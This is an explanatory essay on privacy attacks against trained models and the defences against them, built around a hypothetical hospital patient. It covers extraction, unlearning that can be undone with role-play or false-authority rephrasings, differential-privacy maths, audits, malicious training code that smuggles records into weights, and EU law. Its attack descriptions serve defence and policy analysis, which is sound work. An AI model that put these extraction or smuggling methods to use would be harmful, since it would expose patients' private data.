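Removing repeated text works well against extraction. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data and repeated each between one and 50 times. Their attacker could only query the finished model, but knew the text before each address or number.

In the most direct test, the researchers planted the same 50 secrets in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, at different frequencies. The attacker extracted none of them when they appeared once, 36% when they appeared five times, 90% at ten and 98% at 50. Other models needed more repetition. With Gemma-3-1B, extraction stayed near zero up to ten copies and reached 62% at 50.

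Deleting duplicate letters gives a hospital only part of this benefit. If Anna has visited 20 times, her phone number may appear in 20 letters, no two of which are duplicates. The hospital would have to mask the number itself. Deduplication also does little to protect patients with unique records.

### Unlearning

If Anna asks the hospital to delete her data after training, the hospital can retrain the model without her records. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records.

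*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested four unlearning methods. The researchers trained a language model with three billion parameters on invented biographies of 200 authors, then made it unlearn two of the authors. Three of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely the resulting model resembles one that never saw those two authors.

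The researchers then had another language model rewrite 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles, such as role play or a false claim of authority. A third model scored the answers, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Depending on the method, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the answers leaked, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Microsoft Research publicised the study at the end of November in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026).

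Those percentages probably overstate how much the attack recovered. A person checked ten answers and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Two of the three errors were invented answers that the automatic check had counted as leaks. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name. The researchers compared their results with the model before unlearning, but a model never trained on facts about these authors would have shown how often guesses pass as leaks. Some of the recovery is clearly real, because one model correctly answered that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize.

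When Gupta and colleagues asked plain questions in seven other languages, only 2.95% of the answers leaked, but *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting in one language can weaken substantially in others, especially across scripts. A small model that learned the facts in English may never have been able to give them in Arabic, which would make the low rate less reassuring.

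An attacker with the weights may also be able to partly reverse unlearning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Anthropic study of 23 models that had supposedly unlearned how to hack computers. Fourteen of the models still gave the correct answer the highest probability for most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. In some models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some of the suppressed answers.

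Further training can also undo unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), further training raised two models' accuracy on a forgotten subject from near chance by 28 and 27 percentage points. The methods that looked best before this attack tended to lose the most. Both studies concern general knowledge that probably appeared in many training texts, so one patient's letter may be easier to remove.

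Unlearning can reveal what the hospital removed. The attack in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) identified the subject that a model had unlearned and then reconstructed between 86% and 95% of the forgotten questions on three benchmarks. If the hospital's model responds strangely only to questions about Anna, an attacker can infer that she was a patient.

### Clipping and noise

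Differentially private gradient descent limits what the model learns from each record in the first place. It changes ordinary training in four steps:

1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in it.
2. Clip each gradient by shrinking any that is longer than a chosen length *C* down to that length.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise, and use the result to update the weights.
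4. Keep a running total of the privacy loss, and stop when it reaches the chosen ε.

With batch size *B*, learning rate η and noise multiplier σ, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch}} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

Clipping ensures that Anna's record can shift the sum by at most *C*, however unusual she is, and the noise is scaled to hide a shift of that size. If every step uses all the records, *T* steps reveal as much about her as one measurement that her record shifts by

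$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations of noise. Four times as many steps therefore need twice as much noise. Random batches reduce the loss because Anna's record is missing from most of them.

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, shows how much random batches help. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained it for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of only 0.61 and still guaranteed an ε of 2. Each batch contained about 518,000 of the roughly 13 billion text sequences in the training data, so any one sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch.

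Clipping and noise both affect how much an attacker can extract. Noor and colleagues found that clipping alone delayed extraction in some models, but not reliably. It cut the extraction rate for secrets repeated ten times in Gemma-2-2B from 88% to 41%, but raised the rate for secrets repeated 50 times in Gemma-3-1B from 62% to 83%. When noise was added to clipping, at ε = 5, the attacker extracted none of the secrets in 9,600 tests across four models, even with ten random attempts at each.

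### The limit on membership attacks

The earlier limit on membership inference follows from the definition of differential privacy. Let *S* be the set of all models for which the attacker would answer "Anna is a member". The true-positive rate is the probability that training with Anna's record produces a model in *S*, and the false-positive rate is the probability that training without it does. Differential privacy limits how far the first probability can exceed the second, which gives $\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR} + \delta$. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 0.27% of members at ε = 1 and 810% at ε = 9. It no longer restricts the attacker once ε reaches about 6.9, where the limit reaches 100%.

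But ε and δ alone can make a method look weaker than it is. For noise that adds up as in the formula for μ, the best possible attack satisfies

$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \mu\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *SnapAudit* (2025), a paper on testing private systems, gives the formula that connects μ with ε and δ. By that formula, ε = 9 with δ = 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 1.84, which limits the true-positive rate to just over 10% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That would still expose about 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients in the worst case, but it is a real limit. A hospital comparing private models should therefore ask for the noise level, number of steps and batch sampling as well as ε.

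### The limit on reconstruction

A similar argument limits reconstruction. Suppose the hospital had trained on some other record in place of Anna's. The model would then contain nothing about hers, so the attacker could do no better than the best blind guess. Let κ be the chance that such a guess is close enough to count as a success. Swapping Anna's record back in can raise this chance by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, which gives the limit that Balle and colleagues proved for pure differential privacy:

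$$\Pr[\text{successful reconstruction}] \le \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The earlier limit on guessing a random nine-digit number is an example, with κ equal to one in a billion per guess. An ε of 9 can therefore protect a long random secret very well while guaranteeing little protection against membership inference.

A yes-or-no field gets much less protection because the attacker starts with only two candidates. By Bayes' rule, a model trained with pure differential privacy can multiply the odds of one candidate by at most $e^\varepsilon$. If an attacker who knows all the other records thinks Anna has a 5% chance of being HIV-positive, the model can raise this to at most 12.5% at ε = 1 and 99.8% at ε = 9.

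Balle and colleagues also tested private training against their own attack on handwritten digits. Even large values of ε defeated the attack, with a negligible loss of accuracy. At high levels of privacy, the attack produced realistic digits that were completely wrong. Their theory helps explain why the attack failed. For an attacker who knows almost nothing about a record with *d* fields, the chance of success falls exponentially with *d*, as long as ε grows more slowly than *d*. But hospital records are more predictable, since age and diagnosis already suggest many of the other fields.

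### How much do weaker attackers get?

The proof for private gradient descent assumes an attacker who sees every training step. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), it needs this assumption because theorists have only limited means of analysing an attacker who sees just the final model. Researchers run privacy audits to measure how much this matters. They attack a private model and turn the membership limit around:

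$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

An attack that finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% shows that the true ε is at least about 4.6. Because both rates are estimates, auditors cautiously use a low value for the share of members found and a high value for the false-positive rate. An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't prove one, since a better attack might reveal more.

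*Beyond Membership* (2025) describes audits that give the attacker different levels of access. The most powerful attacker sees every intermediate model. In a "hidden-state" audit, the attacker sees only the final model but may still interfere with training. The weakest attacker plants a record, often a mislabelled or unusual picture called a canary, and can only query the finished model about it. The first audits, in 2019, found far less leakage than the proved limit. By 2021, an attacker with the most access and a specially chosen dataset could nearly reach that limit.

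Limiting the attacker's access protects training data less than many had hoped. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that researchers have measured leakage within about 30% of the proved ε in a broad range of conditions, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. In one such audit, the attacker only had to add a picture to the training data.

*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) points out that some of those figures were too high, because the auditors chose the best of many thresholds using the same data on which they reported the result. A valid version of the planted-picture audit gave a lower bound 74% smaller than the published one when the proved ε was 1, but only 12% smaller when it was 10. The evidence that a query-only attacker can get close to the limit is therefore strong for large ε and weak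 for small ε.

The planted-picture audit also used starting weights chosen to maximise the leak. A hospital that generates its own weights avoids this, but a malicious supplier of base weights could arrange something similar with data traps. For more ordinary records, Noor and colleagues found almost no membership signal when ε was 3, 5 or 8. Their attack scored close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing, although a stronger attack might have done better.

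### The cost in accuracy

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The table compares its percentage scores with those of two non-private models.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
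| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma to be about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. It lost only three points on social situations but more than 28 on general knowledge. This fits Feldman's argument that accuracy on rare cases depends on memorisation, since many trivia answers appear only a few times in the training text. The comparison isn't exact, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2's data and much of its training recipe. But when the researchers tested about a million passages from the training data, they found none that VaultGemma had memorised, whereas every non-private Gemma model had memorised some.

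Private fine-tuning can reduce accuracy too. Noor and colleagues tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. At ε = 5, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B and from 78.8% to 47.4% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. VaultGemma fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about the same as guessing at random among the three possible answers.

These losses may be larger than necessary, because the researchers used the same learning rate and number of passes with and without privacy, and private training often needs different settings. The shared settings also make their finding that no secrets leaked harder to interpret, since a model that has learned little from its training data will have memorised few secrets.

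### What counts as one record?

The guarantee protects whatever the training algorithm counts as one record. For VaultGemma, this is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Sinha and colleagues treat repeated sequences as separate records. Their sampling could include the same document up to seven times. If it fitted into one sequence each time, its protection would weaken from ε = 2 to ε = 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million. In the study by Noor and colleagues, the guarantee weakens from ε = 5 to ε = 250 for a secret that appears 50 times. The attacker extracted no such secrets, which is encouraging, but a guarantee that weak doesn't ensure this result.

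Malicious augmentation can exploit this gap. The following derivation applies the definition of differential privacy to capacity abuse and doesn't come from a published study. Suppose the provider's code spells out Anna's record in the labels of *k* synthetic examples, and the hospital then runs honest private training that counts each example as one record. Changing Anna's record can change all *k* labels. Changing them one at a time gives a chain of datasets $D_0, D_1, \ldots, D_k$, in which each differs from the next in one example. Applying the definition at every link gives

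$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_k)\in S] + \delta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}e^{j\varepsilon}.$$

Anna's protection has weakened from ε to *k*ε. Counting her own real example makes it (*k* + 1)ε, but the difference hardly matters when *k* is large. With 10,000 synthetic examples and ε = 1, the factor is $e^{10{,}000}$, so the guarantee is meaningless. To bring her protection back to 1, the hospital would need an ε of 0.0001 per example.

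A simple calculation shows that the gap is real, although a large factor alone doesn't prove that an attack exists. A guarantee of ε = 1 per example allows an attacker to read a random one-bit label correctly up to 73% of the time. At that accuracy, each label can carry 0.16 bits with an ideal error-correcting code, so the 10,000 labels could carry 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. That is enough for Anna's whole record if it is as short as assumed earlier. Actual private training would probably leak much less, because the model learns each label through clipped and noisy updates.

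The hospital can close this gap by counting everything derived from one patient as a single record and clipping the combined gradient. To do that, it needs to know which patient each example came from, so it has to control the augmentation as well as the training.

### Who runs the private training?

Differentially private training guarantees nothing if the attacker wrote the code. The code could leave out the noise, or generate it from a key that lets the attacker subtract it later. It could also train the model correctly and then write patient records into the low-order bits of its weights. In all three cases, the model might come with a reported ε of 1.

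An audit can catch some of this. The method in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) can detect a privacy violation before a single training run finishes, if the auditor can see the gradients. It is well suited to finding unintentional mistakes in code, but malicious code could evade it by adding proper noise only during the audit, or by hiding the data after the last step the auditor checks.

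Private training also protects only the data it was used on. Sinha and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning does not protect what the base model memorised earlier. VaultGemma's original training was private, but when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without privacy, the attacker extracted 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times.

### Defences compared

In the table, the hospital uses each defence on its own. "Private training" means the hospital runs trusted code and counts all of a patient's data as one record. No row covers facts about the whole dataset.

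| Defence | Attacker who only queries | Attacker who reads the weights | Supplier of data or starting weights | Supplier of training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without scores | Slows membership attacks | No effect | Stops attacks that need scores | Fails: capacity abuse needs only labels |
| Output filter | Stops exact copies of text | No effect | Stops exact copies of text | Fails against encoded data |
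| Secret architecture | Little effect | No effect | Hinders attacks that need a matching stand-in model | No effect |
| Removing duplicates | Strong against extraction, weak for unique records | The same | Removes identical poisoned copies, not varied decoys | No effect: the code can add examples later |
| Unlearning | Weak against determined questioning | Weaker still: further training can restore knowledge | Not a defence against planted data or weights | No effect on data hidden elsewhere |
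| Private training, ε about 1 | Strong | Strong | Strong for each patient | Not applicable: the code must be trusted |
| Private training, ε about 9 | Strong for long random secrets, weak for membership and yes-or-no fields | The same | The same, and data traps can bring the leak close to the limit | Not applicable: the code must be trusted |
| Overwriting low-order bits | No effect | No effect on ordinary memorisation | Little effect | Destroys data in those bits, not data the model has learned |
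| Trusted code and the hospital's own random starting weights | No effect on ordinary memorisation | Hinders reconstruction that needs the starting weights | Stops malicious starting weights, not poisoned data | Removes this attacker |

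## Which attackers do data holders, regulators and courts have to assume?

A hospital has to decide which attackers to plan for before it can choose its defences. It isn't entirely free to decide, because European data protection law requires it to consider anyone who is reasonably likely to extract personal data from a model. Courts in copyright cases have started to ask a similar question about extracting song lyrics and photographs from models.

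### Five settings

The table matches five common settings to the attackers that the experiments make plausible.

| Setting | Attacker to plan for | Further danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted query service | A customer with partial knowledge and several accounts | Someone leaks the weights, or an outsider wrote the training code |
| Openly released weights | Anyone who can read the weights, now or in ten years | An outsider wrote the training code |
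| Secure research environment that exports models | The researcher who exports the model, and everyone who later receives it | An honest researcher brings in a compromised library |
| Hospital federation | The server and the other hospitals, which see updates or combined models | The server alters the model it sends out |
| Company that fine-tunes a downloaded model | The company's own users, and the publisher of the base model | The download includes malicious code |

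It is seldom safe to assume that an attacker has zero knowledge, even for a hosted service. Hospitals publish papers about their models, and other hospitals have similar records that an attacker could use to train shadow models. If someone discovers a new attack on a hosted model, the hospital can add a filter or shut the service down. But it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so an openly released model has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. That is a good reason to train such a model with differential privacy, whose limit on leakage doesn't depend on the attack.

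A passive participant in a federation of hospitals can attack the shared updates without breaking the protocol. Its partners would see nothing unusual, so a contract that forbids the attack would be hard to enforce. This makes it risky for the hospitals to rely on trust, though they may prefer to.

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can more easily deny the publisher access to the fine-tuned model. The publisher must query that model or read its weights to open a data trap or ask for training questions. If the company uses the model only internally, the main danger from the publisher is any code that came with the download.

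### Exporting models from secure research environments

Many health researchers work inside a trusted research environment, a secure system that holds linked records without names, and never receive the patient data themselves. *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models*, from DARE UK, a programme for such environments, describes the rules in Britain. Only approved researchers get in, and staff check every file before it leaves, a step called disclosure control. The rules are meant to stop researchers from removing or copying personal data.

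Staff can check a table of averages for cells that describe only a few patients, but they can't check a model's million weights that way. The GRAIMATTER project therefore drew up DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), which apply before a project begins and while it runs inside a trusted research environment. Checking models still takes expertise that most of these environments may lack. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, a paper on the risks for their managers, calls it "very much a specialist activity" and says managers need only a basic awareness of the danger. The University of Dundee's *GRAIMatter Guidelines and Resources for AI Model Access* lists a later framework, RELEASE-AI, which its researchers presented in 2025.

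A ban on taking personal data out covers both careless and dishonest researchers, but staff need different checks for each. If an honest researcher's model has memorised patient data, staff can estimate the leak by running membership and extraction attacks before they release the model. Those attacks would miss scans that a dishonest researcher had compressed into the low-order bits of the model's parameters, as Li, Ayache and Delingette did in their experiments. To prevent this, staff would have to overwrite those bits, retrain the model themselves from the researcher's recipe, or keep the model inside and let outsiders query it.

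Vetting researchers makes deliberate theft less likely, but it doesn't help when an approved researcher unknowingly imports a malicious library. Removing names gives only partial protection, because a postcode, an age and a rare illness may be enough to identify a patient.

### Documented cases

Deployed models have reproduced training data. Nasr and colleagues extracted thousands of passages from ChatGPT, and a German court has since found that simple requests were enough to get song lyrics from OpenAI's models. Attackers have also compromised machine learning software, as in the 2022 PyTorch case that Foundjem and colleagues describe.

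The research evidence that data can be smuggled out inside a model's weights comes from people such as Song and colleagues, who attacked models they had trained themselves. Their work shows that the method works, but doesn't establish that thieves use it. The PyTorch case makes real thefts of this kind more plausible, because it shows that an attacker can get code into other people's training pipelines, which is probably the hardest step.

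Such a theft would also be hard to notice. Malicious code that sends files over the network produces traffic that an administrator may spot, but a model containing patient records is a file the hospital meant to publish. The number of reported cases is therefore a poor guide to how often such thefts happen.

### When is a model anonymous?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to information about identified or identifiable people, but not to anonymous information. If the hospital's classifier counts as anonymous, the hospital may publish it without treating it as patient data. Otherwise, publishing it discloses personal data, and the hospital needs a legal basis to do so.

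In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered no. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even if they look nothing like the original records. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice in order to imitate it. For the rest, regulators have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

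- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data directly from the model;
- the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

The assessment has to cover all the means the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include the training data, how the hospital releases the model, other information an attacker could get, the cost and time involved, and foreseeable technology. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one anybody can download. Regulators should still consider unintended access, so the hospital can't simply assume that its weights will stay secret.

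The test applies to every person, so a low average isn't enough to pass it. A hospital that reported only the average would miss highly exposed patients like those Knolle and colleagues found, and these patients are the most likely to make its model fail.

The EDPB says a developer could test for membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction attacks. It warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. It also wants regulators to check code review reports, which matter most when an outsider wrote the code. The hospital should document the threat model behind its defences, the ratio of training data to parameters, and who tested the model and how. If a regulator can't confirm from these documents that the defences worked, it may find that the hospital has broken its duty to demonstrate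 compliance, even if nobody has extracted a record.

Whether a model is anonymous also matters to companies that use models developed by others. If a developer collected data unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. If the model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it should have made an appropriate check that the developer didn't obtain the data unlawfully.

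The EDPB does not define "insignificant" numerically. Jebreel and colleagues would dismiss the attack in the rare-cancer example because most of the people it flagged were false positives. But an insurer could still charge more to everyone the attack flagged, and the EDPB's definition of identification now includes the ability to treat a person differently.

### Anonymous to whom?

In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation in July 2026, explain what this means in practice. They concern data in general, but much of their reasoning also applies to models.

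They include a list of people who might try to identify someone, from rogue employees, neighbours and investigative journalists to unethical companies, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. Not all of them matter in every case, but an organisation shouldn't exclude one just because it seems to lack a motive, since motives are hard to establish and can change. It also has to consider that an attacker could hire help. For example, a business partner without the skill to run LiRA could pay somebody who has it.

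Legal bans carry more weight than contracts. The EDPB assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches in comparable situations. Documented incidents therefore matter legally as well as practically. A contractual promise not to attack a model doesn't count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection.

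For inferences about a person, the guidelines use a comparison familiar from differential privacy. Let *D* be the original data, *D′* the same data without anything about John Smith, and *A* the process that produces the released version. If someone can infer a fact about him equally well from *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D′*), the inference comes from knowledge of the population, not from his data. If the inference works only with *A*(*D*), the release relates to him. By this test, a model that helps someone guess that Anna smokes hasn't revealed her data if a model trained without her record would support the same guess.

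The comparison removes everything about the person, not just one row or one passage of text, so a differential privacy guarantee directly addresses the legal question only if it covers all of a patient's data together. The inference must also be about one person, so the share of women among the hospital's patients would not normally count, even if a competitor wanted to know it.

In capacity abuse, only the malicious provider knows how to decode the patient records stored in the model. The EDPB holds that if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data are indirectly personal for the sender too. On that reasoning, the hospital would be releasing personal data, even though it can't read the records and doesn't know the model contains them.

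The law may change again, because the European Commission has proposed redefining personal data in line with the *SRB* ruling as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor expressed clear unease about this change in February 2026.

### Does a model contain a copy?

Copyright law protects authors against copying, so courts have to decide whether a model that can reproduce a song contains a copy of it. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about different models.

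In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI after getting song lyrics out of its models with requests as simple as asking for the chorus of "Atemlos". The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the court compared the output with the originals and concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model. The court didn't need to know how the model stored them, saying that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025).

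In London, the picture agency Getty Images argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Mrs Justice Smith rejected this, holding in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of learned patterns and features.

Both rulings went to appeal. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and the law firm MME (2026) expects that the case could reach the Court of Justice. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal, writing in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that reasonable lawyers might differ on the point. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

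GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court again treated memorisation as reproduction, because fairly simple prompts produced the songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds the picture or song.

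The comparison with a compressed file works for a song that the model can reproduce, but not for the training data as a whole, because a language model has far too little capacity to hold most of the text it trained on. The London judge's description is right for most of the training data but not for every picture, since Stable Diffusion had memorised the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. A model can contain some works and not others, so courts need evidence about the particular work in dispute.

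Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts in copyright cases will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. They think this is the most likely outcome under the present rules, but find it unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. When the paper was written, American courts had rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative of everything it trained on, but had not yet ruled on whether it can be a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in such cases, and says that he had no clients as of July 2026.

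The Court of Justice may say more in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*, Google argues that its Gemini models don't store the publisher's articles. The court's adviser gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The finding reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* concerns chatbots that fetch articles from the web as they answer, which they can do whether or not the model has memorised anything.

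A test based on easy extraction would protect less than data protection law does. Suppose the hospital's text generator reproduces Anna's letter once in 10,000 attempts. Few people would call that easy, but an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting the letter at least once. The attacker would still have to recognise it. The hospital's classifier cannot output the letter, so it would raise no question of copying, but it might still reveal that Anna was a patient.
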